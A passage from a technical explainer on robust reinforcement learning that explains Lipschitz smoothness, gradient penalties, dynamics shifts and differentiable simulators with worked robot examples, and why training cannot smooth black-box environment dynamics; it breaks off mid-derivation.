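# Regularising unknown transition dynamics in robust reinforcement learning

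## Policies, transition dynamics and Lipschitz smoothness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Engineers use it to train walking robots, game players and machine controllers, usually in a simulator because thousands of falls would damage a real robot. Robust reinforcement learning deals with differences between training and use, such as a floor that is more slippery than the simulated one, a sensor that is slightly off, or a person bumping the machine.

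Much of that work relies on smoothness, meaning that a small change in a function's input produces only a small change in its output. Regularisation, which adds a term to the training objective to favour solutions with a chosen property, can make a neural network smoother. The environment, which determines where the robot's foot ends up, is harder to regularise because it is usually a black box that returns next states and rewards but not its equations or derivatives.

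### A walking robot as a decision process

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the transition dynamics $f$, the rule by which the environment turns a state and an action into the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. If transitions are random, the dynamics give a probability distribution $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$ over next states. The deterministic rule $f$ is the special case where one next state has all the probability.

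For a walking robot, the state covers the angle and speed of every joint, the tilt of the body, and how fast the body is moving and turning. An action is typically a target position for each joint, which a conventional low-level controller converts into motor torques. The transition dynamics describe how gravity, friction, the motors and the ground then change the robot's state over the next fraction of a second. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) train a Unitree G1 humanoid in this way. Their reward is a weighted sum of terms, including terms for horizontal velocity (weight +1.5) and sliding feet (weight −0.2).

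The policy $\pi$ is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action. In the G1 work, the network has three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. The goal of training is to find the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Panchal and colleagues use, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. During training, many policies sample the action from a distribution centred on the network's output.

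The value function is the same discounted sum, looked at from a particular starting point:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

A robot standing upright has a high value, and one tipping past its toes has a low one. A variant, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, fixes the first action as well as the first state. Nobody can compute either exactly for a humanoid, so a second network, the critic, estimates the value from experience, and the training algorithm uses the estimate to judge which actions turned out better than expected. The robot does not need the critic after training, so Panchal and colleagues give theirs the body's linear velocity, which the simulator provides but the hardware cannot.

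Joined together, policy and environment form the closed loop, $s \mapsto f(s, \pi(s))$, which maps each state directly to the next.

### Lipschitz continuity

A function $g$ is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number $L$ such that, for every pair of inputs,

$$\|g(x_1) - g(x_2)\| \le L\,\|x_1 - x_2\|.$$

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest valid $L$, which is the largest factor by which $g$ can stretch the distance between two inputs. A smaller constant means a smoother function. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) illustrates the one-dimensional case with two lines, of slopes $L$ and $-L$, drawn through any point of the graph. The rest of the graph stays between them.

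For differentiable functions, it is more practical to find the Lipschitz constant from derivatives. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), restates the standard result that on a convex domain (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the Lipschitz constant of a function with a single output equals the largest norm of its gradient. For a function with several outputs, the constant equals the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

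The function $g(x) = 2\sin x$ has derivative $2\cos x$, which never exceeds 2 in size, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. Moving the input from 0 to 0.1 moves the output by 0.1997, just under the 0.2 that this constant allows. A global constant like this one must hold for all pairs of inputs, while a local constant only has to hold within some neighbourhood and may differ from one neighbourhood to the next. Near the top of the wave, between 1.5 and 1.6, the slope stays below 0.15 in size, so a local constant of 0.15 is enough there. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, point out that one number cannot suit every region of the input space, so a global limit can rule out the best solution. For example, a walking policy may need to react sharply when a foot touches down and hardly at all in mid-stride.

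A function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant $L$. An example is the function $h$ with $h(x) = 0$ for negative $x$ and $h(x) = 1$ otherwise. The inputs −0.0005 and 0.0005 are 0.001 apart and their outputs differ by 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1,000. For inputs a millionth apart on either side of the jump, the ratio is a million, and it grows without bound as the inputs get closer. Yet the slope of $h$ is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so sampling slopes to measure smoothness would wrongly suggest that $h$ is flat.

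The usual Lipschitz condition on transition dynamics limits how far apart two nearby states can end up after the same action: $\|f(s_1,a) - f(s_2,a)\| \le L_f \|s_1 - s_2\|$ for every $a$. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* that impacts change the state discontinuously, so robot dynamics are often not globally Lipschitz. For example, when a robot walks in an idealised simulator with rigid ground, a foot that reaches the ground within the current time step stops immediately, while a foot a millimetre higher keeps its full speed until the next time step.

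The constant $L_f$ also depends on how one measures distance. A robot's state mixes angles, speeds and lengths, and switching the lengths from metres to millimetres changes $L_f$ even though the robot is the same.

### How a smoothness penalty works

Suppose $g_\theta$ is an ordinary neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is the loss that training already minimises. The penalty that Chen and colleagues describe adds the size of the gradient with respect to the input:

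$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x g_\theta(x)\|.$$

The penalty coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for smoothness. For example, suppose a network has a single weight, $g_w(x) = wx$, and one training example with input 1 and correct output 3. Without a penalty, training minimises $(w-3)^2$ and finds $w = 3$, so the Lipschitz constant is also 3. With the penalty, the objective becomes $(w-3)^2 + \lambda|w|$, which for $\lambda = 1$ has its minimum at $w = 2.5$. The Lipschitz constant falls by a sixth, but the output now misses its target by 0.5. If $\lambda$ is 6 or more, the minimum is at $w = 0$ and the function is constant.

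In a deep network the input gradient is no longer a single weight, and differentiating its norm with respect to the weights takes two backward passes. The software first runs the network forward and computes the ordinary loss. It then differentiates the output with respect to the input, recording every operation, and computes the norm of this gradient. A second backward pass through the record gives the derivative of the norm with respect to the weights. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces this method, called double backpropagation, to Drucker and Le Cun in 1992. As *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains, the method involves mixed second derivatives but doesn't require forming the full matrix of them. It takes a few lines of code in current software.

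*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach adds significant graphics memory overhead, and instead limits the spectral norm of the network's weight matrices. This works because when one function feeds into another, the Lipschitz constant of the whole is at most the product of the two constants. Limiting the layers' constants therefore also limits the network's, though the resulting bound is often loose.

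A gradient penalty does not guarantee a small Lipschitz constant. The constant is the largest gradient norm over all inputs, and Luo and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard, which makes it infeasible in practice for large networks. Training therefore penalises the gradient only at the training inputs, and the gradient can still be large between them.

Stripped down, the method is a repeated update of the weights, with step size $\eta$ and $R(\theta)$ standing for whatever measure of roughness one has chosen:

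$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\nabla_\theta R(\theta)\right).$$

The update requires parameters $\theta$ that the training algorithm can change, a measure $R$ that it can compute, and a derivative of $R$ with respect to $\theta$, which shows how to change the parameters to make the function smoother. A neural network normally provides all three, but a black-box environment does not. Even when the derivative exists, it can be zero for some parameters. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* gives the example of a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. The network's slope depends on the biases (the constants added inside each unit) only through which units are switched on, so a plain gradient penalty has zero derivative with respect to the biases.

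### Bad sensors, shoves and changed physics

"Robust" can refer to at least three different threats, and a defence against one need not help with the others.

An observation perturbation is an error in the agent's observation that leaves the true state unchanged. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) gives the example of a car with a faulty GPS reading, which plans a route from the wrong position and drives into a wall. If $\nu(s)$ is the false reading, the policy picks its action from $\nu(s)$ but the environment transitions from the true state $s$, so $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(\nu(s_t)))$.

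A one-off displacement changes the true state once, while the sensors remain accurate and the physics stays the same. For example, someone shoves a robot, which then has to continue from an unfamiliar posture. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that even a tiny displacement can have a large effect on the trajectory. Under a policy trained with Dreamer V3, two runs of a simulated walker that started $10^{-4}$ units apart ended up on clearly different trajectories, as did two runs of a pole balancing on a cart. This does not necessarily mean the policy fails, since such trajectories can stay indefinitely in a region of high reward. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, displace the surroundings rather than the agent. In the cooking game Overcooked, they place an onion or dish on an empty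 counter before play begins, which significantly reduces the rewards of standard agents.

A dynamics shift occurs when a policy trained under transition dynamics $f$ is used under different dynamics $f'$, which apply at every step. For example, the real robot may be heavier than the simulated one, or the floor may be wet. Chen and colleagues test policies under such shifts by scaling the mass and friction of all bodies in the simulator by factors from 0.2 to 1.8, which gives a grid of 121 altered environments. Theoretical work in this area usually fixes an uncertainty set, the set of transition dynamics under which a policy must perform well.

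A one-dimensional example shows the difference between the transition dynamics, the policy and the closed loop. Let $s$ be a robot's forward lean and let $f(s,a) = 1.2s + a$, so that an uncorrected lean grows by a fifth at each step. The policy $\pi(s) = -0.7s$ counteracts the lean, and the resulting closed loop, $s \mapsto 0.5s$, halves it at each step.

- If the lean sensor always reads 0.1 too high, the loop becomes $s \mapsto 0.5s - 0.07$, and the robot settles into a permanent backward lean of 0.14.
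- After a single shove of 0.1, the lean runs through 0.05 and 0.025 and is below 0.0001 within ten steps.
- With a load on its back that turns the 1.2 into 1.8, the loop becomes $s \mapsto 1.1s$. A lean of 0.1 is 0.26 after ten steps and still growing.

So a policy that recovers perfectly from shoves can still fall over under a load, and shove tests alone would not reveal this. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns that some papers use "robust reinforcement learning" to mean robustness to changed dynamics, which should not be confused with its own subject, robustness to false observations. Wang and Liu report that existing robust training methods, designed for other threats, may not suit their displaced kitchens.

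### Two distances between distributions

When the next state is deterministic, the size of a dynamics shift is the distance between $f(s,a)$ and $f'(s,a)$. If the next state is random, the size depends heavily on how the two next-state probability distributions are compared.

Total variation distance compares the probabilities that two distributions assign and ignores how far apart the outcomes lie. For densities $p$ and $q$ it is $\frac{1}{2}\int |p(x) - q(x)|\,dx$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Wasserstein distance counts how far probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other:

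$$W(p,q) = \inf_{j} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim j}\left[\,d(x,y)\,\right],$$

where $j$ ranges over all ways of pairing the outcomes of $p$ with those of $q$, and $d$ is the ordinary distance between them.

Suppose the robot's foot lands at exactly 0 under the training dynamics and at exactly 0.01 metres under the real ones. Both distributions are point masses that do not overlap, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and would still be 1 if the foot landed a kilometre away. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01, because all the probability has to move one centimetre. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres is added to both landing points, total variation drops to about 0.04 while Wasserstein stays at 0.01. Total variation in effect measures the gap relative to the noise. Asadi and colleagues argue that Wasserstein better fits the intuitive sense of a close approximation,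 using a similar example in which an environment randomly adds or subtracts one constant and a model of it uses a slightly different constant.

The choice of distance between next-state distributions also determines which dynamics count as smooth. If nothing in an environment ever moves, each state leads to itself, and the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of 1 under Wasserstein distance. Under total variation, two states 0.01 apart lead to next-state distributions at distance 1, a ratio of 100. This ratio grows without limit as the states get closer, so there is no finite Lipschitz constant. For this reason, work on continuous states, such as *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024), commonly states the Lipschitz assumption for random dynamics in terms of Wasserstein distance.

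If the value function $V$ has Lipschitz constant $L_V$, its expected values under two distributions differ by at most $L_V \cdot W$, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between them. With $L_V = 5$ per metre, the foot that lands a centimetre off changes the expected value by at most 0.05. If all values lie between 0 and 100, the corresponding total variation bound is 100, which is the largest difference possible anyway. But the Wasserstein bound requires a value function without jumps. If that centimetre is the difference between standing on a stair and stepping off its edge, $V$ may have no finite Lipschitz constant, and only the total variation bound still holds.

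## Why an environment's smoothness cannot be trained

A black-box environment meets none of the three requirements for a smoothness penalty, because it has no weights to train, its roughness can be only partly observed, and it returns no derivatives. The missing derivatives are partly a result of how the software is written, and several simulators now provide them. The lack of weights is a more basic obstacle, because changing the transition dynamics changes the problem the policy has to solve.

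### Nothing to adjust

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the policy and the critic, while the transition dynamics $f$ only supply the next state.

A simulator does contain numbers that a programmer could adjust, such as masses, friction coefficients and the stiffness of the ground. Call them $\phi$. Nothing prevents the programmer from handing them to the optimiser along with the policy's weights and minimising

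$$-J(\theta; f_\phi) + \lambda R(f_\phi),$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $R$ measures the roughness of the dynamics. The optimiser would probably soften the floor, thicken the air and weaken gravity, since all of these make falls slower and impacts gentler. It would end up with a policy that walks well on a mattress on the moon. The real floor is as hard as before, so the training has created a dynamics shift of its own.

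Engineers can sometimes change the real dynamics. Fitting rubber soles to a robot softens its impacts, so a simulator with softer contacts is then the accurate one. Engineers also choose where the policy ends and the environment begins. If a conventional controller inside the leaning robot, with $f(s,a) = 1.2s + a$, already applies a correction of $-0.7s$, the dynamics for the learned policy become $0.5s + a$, which are much smoother in $s$. The smoothness comes from the controller's feedback, and gravity still pulls on the robot as before. In both cases a person redesigns the machine, and training then treats the new dynamics as fixed.

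### Measuring smoothness from samples

Suppose the dynamics are deterministic and two recorded transitions start from different states with the same action. The distance between the next states divided by the distance between the starting states cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant $L_f$, so the largest such ratio in a data set is a lower bound on $L_f$. No finite number of samples gives an upper bound, because the dynamics may change more steeply between the sampled points.

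For example, let $s$ be the position in metres where a robot's foot lands on a one-metre board, and keep the action fixed. The next state is $0.5s$, except in a crack between 0.53 and 0.54, where the foot catches and the next state is $0.5s + 0.3$. The next state jumps by 0.3 at each edge of the crack, so the dynamics have no finite Lipschitz constant. But samples at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 all miss the crack, and the ratio of the change in next state to the change in $s$ is 0.5 between every pair of them, so the dynamics look smooth. Even 100 uniformly random landing points all miss the crack with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

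Even samples on both sides of the crack don't show whether the dynamics jump there. Samples at 0.535 and 0.525 give a ratio of $0.305/0.01 = 30.5$, which could come from a jump or from a steep but continuous slope. In one dimension, joining the sampled points with straight lines gives a function that fits every observation and has a Lipschitz constant equal to the largest ratio. Ruling out a jump or a larger constant requires knowledge from outside the data, such as the equations of motion.

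Random transitions make even the lower bound uncertain. Two runs from the same state with the same action can end in different places, which would give an infinite ratio because the distance between the starting points is zero. Measuring smoothness would require estimating the whole distribution of next states at each starting point and then comparing the distributions.

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, estimated such a constant for a simulated drone that flies to a destination among moving obstacles while an attacker falsifies its satellite positioning. Their theory assumes a degree of smoothness, and they used the estimates to check whether that assumption is reasonable. The study compares DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, with an action-robust version trained against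 an adversary that controls part of each action. For the estimates, they collected states and actions from the flights of trained policies, rescaled the variables to comparable units, and compared each sample with a neighbouring one. They did this under normal conditions and at strength 0.25 of an adversarial curriculum, a schedule of progressively stronger false observations.

| Policy | Estimated transition constant, nominal | Under the adversarial curriculum |
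|---|---|---|
| Plain DDPG | 1.509 | 1.127 |
| Action-robust DDPG | 1.420 | 1.094 |

So one simulator has four estimates, and the action-robust figure falls by 23% under false observations, even though these don't change the drone's physics or make the airspace smoother. The estimates cover only the states the drone visited, which depend partly on its policy. On the cracked board, a policy that always steps short of 0.5 would produce data with a constant of 0.5, however many steps it took. Other differences may also contribute to the drop, since the sampled states may include the false readings, and rescaling each data set by its own spread would change the unit of distance.

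The drone's equations contain a jump that these estimates miss. With no obstacles nearby, the drone flies straight towards its target at a constant speed $C$, even when it is very close. Two drones a millimetre apart on opposite sides of the target therefore fly in opposite directions, pass each other, and end the time step almost $2C\,\Delta T$ apart, where $\Delta T$ is the length of the step. The ratio of their final distance to their initial distance grows without limit as they start closer together, so the equations have no finite Lipschitz constant around the target. Data from flights that end on arrival would almost never include such a pair. For those flights, 1.420 may describe the dynamics well enough, but it gives no information about a drone that has to hover at its destination.

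The critic in the same study gives some idea of how much the pair method can underestimate a Lipschitz constant, because one can compute a network's derivatives, unlike those of a black-box environment. For the action-robust critic, comparing pairs gives a constant of 6.047, while the 95th percentile of the gradient norm over the sampled states is 8.069. A Lipschitz constant can't be smaller than the gradient norm anywhere in the region, so if both figures use the same units, the pair estimate is at least a quarter too low. Under the curriculum, the pair estimate falls to 5.584 while the gradient figure rises to 8.402.

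### Two meanings of "non-differentiable"

People use "non-differentiable" for two unrelated problems. In one, the derivative exists but the software doesn't provide it. For example, a frictionless pendulum responds smoothly to every push, but if a compiled program simulates it and returns only the next angle, the training algorithm has no equations to differentiate. A physical robot poses the same problem because its physics has no source code.

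In other cases the function has no derivative at certain states, and rewriting the program will not produce one. Contact is the usual cause. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, give the example of a ball thrown towards a wall. A throw that is slightly too low stops at the wall and a slightly higher one flies over it, so the distance travelled jumps at the throw that just clears the wall. The corner of a box is another source, because the direction in which the surface pushes back changes abruptly from one face to the next. So is Coulomb friction, the standard model of dry friction, in which the force always opposes the sliding. If a foot slides left at a millimetre per second and then right at the same speed, a friction force of 5 newtons becomes 5 newtons in the opposite direction.

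A function can be smooth in the Lipschitz sense without having a derivative everywhere. The ReLU function has a corner at zero, yet its Lipschitz constant is 1. Such corners rarely cause trouble, but jumps do, because a function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant to reduce.

A simulator can have either problem without the other. The pendulum program is smooth but closed. A bouncing ball written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, is open but has jumps. PyTorch's automatic differentiation still returns a derivative for it, but only for the branch of the program that ran (ball hits wall, or ball clears wall). This derivative is correct on that side of the jump but doesn't account for the jump itself.

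### The part of the closed loop that training can reach

Training cannot change $f$, but it can change the closed loop, $F(s) = f(s, \pi(s))$. Where the derivatives exist, the chain rule splits the loop's sensitivity into parts:

$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{d\pi}{ds}.$$

Here $\partial f/\partial s$ is the effect of the current state on the next one when the action stays the same, $\partial f/\partial a$ is the effect of the action, and $d\pi/ds$ is how strongly the policy reacts to a change in the state. Training can set $d\pi/ds$ directly. The other two derivatives are properties of the environment, so training can't change their values at any given state and action, though it can steer the robot towards states and actions where they are small.

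It might seem enough to penalise the whole expression and let the optimiser deal with whatever part it can reach. Gradient descent would then need the derivative of the penalty with respect to the policy's weights. With a single state variable, a single action and a single weight $\theta$, write $D$ for $dF/ds$ and $\pi_s$ for $d\pi/ds$. The derivative of the penalty $D^2$ is

$$\frac{d(D^2)}{d\theta} = 2D\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial s\,\partial a} + \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a^2}\,\pi_s\right)\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi_s}{\partial\theta}\right].$$

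The policy network supplies $\pi_s$, $\partial\pi/\partial\theta$ and $\partial\pi_s/\partial\theta$. Everything else, including most of $D$, comes from the environment. The second derivatives of $f$ appear because changing the weights changes the action, and the environment may be more sensitive at the new action than at the old one. These derivatives vanish if $f$ is linear, but $\partial f/\partial a$ remains, and without it the optimiser cannot determine which way to change the weights. For example, wiring a motor backwards would flip the sign of $\partial f/\partial a$, so the reaction that used to steady the robot would tip it over.

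The leaning robot makes this concrete if its fixed correction of 0.7 becomes an adjustable strength $k$:

$$s' = 1.2s + u, \qquad u = -ks,$$

where $s'$ is the next lean and $u$ is the action. Substituting gives $s' = (1.2 - k)s$. The factor 1.2 belongs to the environment and is the same for every policy, while the closed-loop factor is $1.2 - k$. The lean shrinks when this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the loop is stable for any $k$ between 0.2 and 2.2. For positive $k$, the policy's own Lipschitz constant is simply $k$.

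| Correction $k$ | Closed-loop factor | Size of the lean after 20 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 38.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0008 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.2 | −1.0 | 1 |
| 2.5 | −1.3 | 190 |

The smoothest possible policy has $k = 0$. It does not respond to the lean, which grows about 38-fold in 20 steps. The policy with $k = 1.2$ removes the lean in one step but is less smooth. At $k = 2.5$, the policy overcorrects so strongly that the robot swings from side to side, farther each time.

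A smoothness penalty on the policy alone can make a working controller unstable. Suppose training starts from a lean of 1 and minimises the squared lean after one step plus a penalty on the policy, $(1.2-k)^2 + \lambda k^2$. The minimum is at a correction of $k = 1.2/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, $k$ is 0.6 and the lean falls by 40% at each step. With $\lambda = 5$, $k$ is 0.2 and the lean never shrinks, and with any larger penalty it grows. The threshold of 5 depends on the environment's factor of 1.2, which the penalty does not include.

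Combining the Lipschitz constants of the environment and the policy does not give a useful bound here. The closed loop's constant is at most the environment's constant in $s$ plus the product of its constant in $a$ and the policy's constant, which is $1.2 + k$ for positive $k$. This bound is lowest at $k = 0$, where the robot falls over. The actual factor is $1.2 - k$, because the policy's reaction cancels part of the environment's. The bound misses this cancellation because Lipschitz constants measure only the size of each reaction, not its sign.

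### Simulators with derivatives

Several simulators provide the derivatives that a black box withholds. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists Brax, MuJoCo and its version MJX, DiffTaichi, and NVIDIA's Warp and Newton. As *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) describes them, such simulators represent the dynamics as a differentiable function from state and action to next state. The software first runs the policy forward and records a trajectory, then works backwards through it. *Improving generalization of robot locomotion policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes one backward step, for a loss $\mathcal{L}$, as

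$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_t} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{t+1}}\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_t} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{t+1}}\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}.$$

The calculation then continues from the actions into the policy's weights. With these derivatives, a training algorithm can compute $dF/ds$, and if the simulator also provides second derivatives, it can train the policy to make the closed loop smoother. This solves the problem of missing derivatives but leaves $f$ unchanged, because training changes only the policy's weights.

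The derivatives also describe the simulator, which only approximates the robot. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) state in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* that they call a gradient estimate unbiased when it is correct on average for the objective inside the simulation. They treat errors in the transfer to the real world separately. A learned dynamics model, a network trained to predict the next state, has the same limitation.

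Around contacts, even the simulator's own derivatives can be misleading. Suh and colleagues compare two estimates of how the expected reward changes with the policy's weights. The first-order estimate averages derivatives from the simulator. The zeroth-order estimate adds random noise to the actions and uses only the resulting rewards, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. They show that the first-order estimate is correct on average if the dynamics are locally Lipschitz and the cost is continuously differentiable, while the zeroth-order estimate allows jumps in both. The guarantee for the simulator's derivatives therefore assumes some of the smoothness that a penalty would be meant to create.

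Their simplest counterexample is an outcome that jumps from 0 to 1 as the action crosses zero, like the function $h$ in the discussion of Lipschitz continuity. When noise is added to the action, the average outcome rises gradually, so its slope is positive. But the derivative in every run is zero, so the average derivative is also zero however many runs are used, and there is no variance between runs to reveal the error.

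Replacing the jump with a steep ramp fixes this only in theory. Suppose the ramp is 0.001 wide, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the action is centred on the ramp. The true slope of the average outcome is about 0.4. Each run has a 0.0004 probability of landing on the ramp, where the derivative is 1,000. Everywhere else the derivative is zero. A batch of 100 runs misses the ramp 96% of the time and gives an estimate of 0. If one run hits it, the estimate is 10, about 25 times too large. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias", because the estimate is right in the long run but wrong in any batch of realistic size, usually with no variation between runs to reveal the error.

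Their experiments follow the same pattern. In one task, a block pushes a second block towards a goal over 200 steps, and a spring models the contact between them. The first-order estimate does better when the spring constant is 10, and the zeroth-order estimate does better when it is 1,000. In a tennis-like game, a 21-parameter policy trained on first-order estimates still misses many balls, while one trained on zeroth-order estimates learns to return them. Long trajectories also cause difficulty because the derivative of a late state with respect to an early one is a product with one factor per step. For the robot with $k = 0$, this product already reaches 38 after 20 steps. For a chaotic double pendulum, the first-order estimate becomes more scattered than the zeroth-order one as the trajectory gets longer.

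Onoda and colleagues repeated these experiments four years later and partly disagree about the cause. They confirm that explicit jumps bias the first-order estimate, but in the stiff pushing task, where they had also expected bias, they found that stiffness produced scatter instead. They then tested three standard simulated tasks, CartPole, Hopper and Ant, making the ground contact 50 times stiffer than usual for the one-legged Hopper and 10 times stiffer for the four-legged Ant. A method that weights the two estimates at every time step, giving less weight to whichever scatters more, did best on both Hopper and Ant without any test for jumps. Onoda and colleagues conclude that scatter matters more than bias on these benchmarks, which is encouraging for training policies through simulators with hard contacts. The Hopper results also support the older warning, since first-order estimates alone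 did worse there than zeroth-order estimates, which use no derivatives of the simulator.

### Finite differences

A simulator without derivatives can still yield approximate ones. To estimate how the next state depends on the $j$-th state variable, one runs a step from $s$, runs another from a copy of $s$ with that variable increased by a small amount $\delta$, and computes

$$\frac{f(s + \delta e_j, a) - f(s, a)}{\delta},$$

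where $e_j$ is 1 in position $j$ and 0 elsewhere. Every state variable and every action variable needs its own run. A robot with 40 state variables and 12 joint targets takes 53 simulated steps for each state, including the unperturbed one. For a batch of 10,000 states that is 530,000 steps, before any estimate of the second derivatives.

The method also requires a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, which a physical robot in mid-fall cannot do. Random transitions add noise, and dividing by a small $\delta$ magnifies it. If the next state has random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.001 and $\delta$ is also 0.001, the typical error in the estimated derivative is 1.4, more than the leaning robot's factor of 1.2. Using the same random numbers in both runs usually solves this in a simulator, but a physical disturbance such as a gust of wind cannot be repeated exactly. At a jump,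 the estimate keeps growing as $\delta$ shrinks. For a jump of 0.5, it is about 50 with $\delta = 0.01$ and about 5,000 with $\delta = 0.0001$.

*Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (Saleh, Ghaffari et al., 2022) uses a related method to estimate how the reward depends on the policy. The method runs the policy once, returns to a state along the way, changes one action slightly, and lets the policy continue from there. If the dynamics are deterministic and the changes are very small, branching once for every action variable at every time step gives the exact policy gradient. The paper's robot leg has two motorised joints and makes 8,000 decisions in two seconds, so an exact gradient takes 16,000 branches. A branch runs for 4,000 steps on average, so one policy update takes 64 million simulated steps. In practice, a random selection of branches gives an estimate that is correct on average.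 The method trained a policy that caught the real leg after a drop, while the standard algorithms in the comparison failed to learn the simulated task.

Even with that many runs, training does not change the leg's dynamics. Saleh and colleagues assume that the transition dynamics are smooth under Wasserstein distance, an assumption they need to guarantee that each update improves the policy. Their method regularises only the policy, by limiting how much each update changes the action and the action's sensitivity to the observation.

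### Softened contacts

A simulator can also avoid jumps by making its contacts softer. Chen and colleagues mention compliant contact models as one way to handle impacts, though they regularise the critic locally instead. In the simplest such model, the ground is a spring that pushes back in proportion to how far the foot has sunk into it. The force starts from zero at the surface, so the next state no longer jumps when the foot touches down.

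The dynamics then have a finite local Lipschitz constant at touchdown, which depends on the stiffness of the spring. With a one-kilogram foot and a one-millisecond time step, each extra metre of depth changes the foot's velocity after one step by 1 metre per second on a spring of 1,000 newtons per metre, and by 100 metres per second on a spring of 100,000 newtons per metre. But a foot at rest sinks almost a centimetre into the softer ground and only a tenth of a millimetre into the harder ground. Making the simulated floor more like concrete therefore makes the dynamics less smooth. Suh and colleagues report the same trade-off for friction, where a narrower ramp between sliding left and sliding right is more realistic but makes the derivatives less reliable. They also try rounding off the top of the wall with a dome, which turns the jump in the ball's flight into a steep slope.

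Softening is the only remedy that changes $f$, and it does so by simulating a different floor. This can be worthwhile if the real robot can tolerate the difference. However, the programmer chooses the stiffness, and training it with a smoothness penalty would always lead to the softest floor available. Suh and colleagues suggest starting with soft contacts and making them more realistic as training goes on. The policy then gets useful derivatives early on and still has to cope with nearly rigid ground at the end.

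Adding random noise to the actions has a similar effect without changing the simulator. With noise, a throw aimed just above the wall sometimes hits it, so the average distance changes gradually with the aim, even though each throw either clears the wall or doesn't. For an outcome that jumps from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the average a maximum slope of about 4. If the robot is later used without the noise, the jump returns at full size.

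The noise can still lead to a more cautious policy. Suh and colleagues simulate a ball that strikes a pivoting bar and should transfer as much angular momentum to it as possible. The best hit is close to the point where the ball would miss the bar. Training on first-order gradient estimates moves the aim past that point and cannot recover. With zeroth-order estimates, some of the noisy throws miss and lower the average reward, so training settles on an aim a safe distance from that point, but the point itself does not move.

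## What follows when the environment happens to be smooth

Since training cannot make an environment smooth, much of the theory assumes that it already is. It usually concludes that the value function is then Lipschitz too, so nearly identical states have nearly the same value. There are two versions of this result. One holds only if the closed loop barely stretches distances. The other needs no such condition because it measures the distance between next-state distributions differently, but it excludes almost all deterministic physical systems.

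### From a smooth closed loop to a smooth value function

Take deterministic dynamics and a fixed policy. Let $L_F$ be the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop $F(s) = f(s,\pi(s))$, and let $L_R$ be the Lipschitz constant of the reward under that policy, $r(s,\pi(s))$. Start two copies of a robot a distance $d$ apart. After one step they are at most $L_F d$ apart, after two steps at most $L_F^2 d$, and after $t$ steps at most $L_F^t d$. Their rewards at step $t$ therefore differ by at most $L_R L_F^t d$. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

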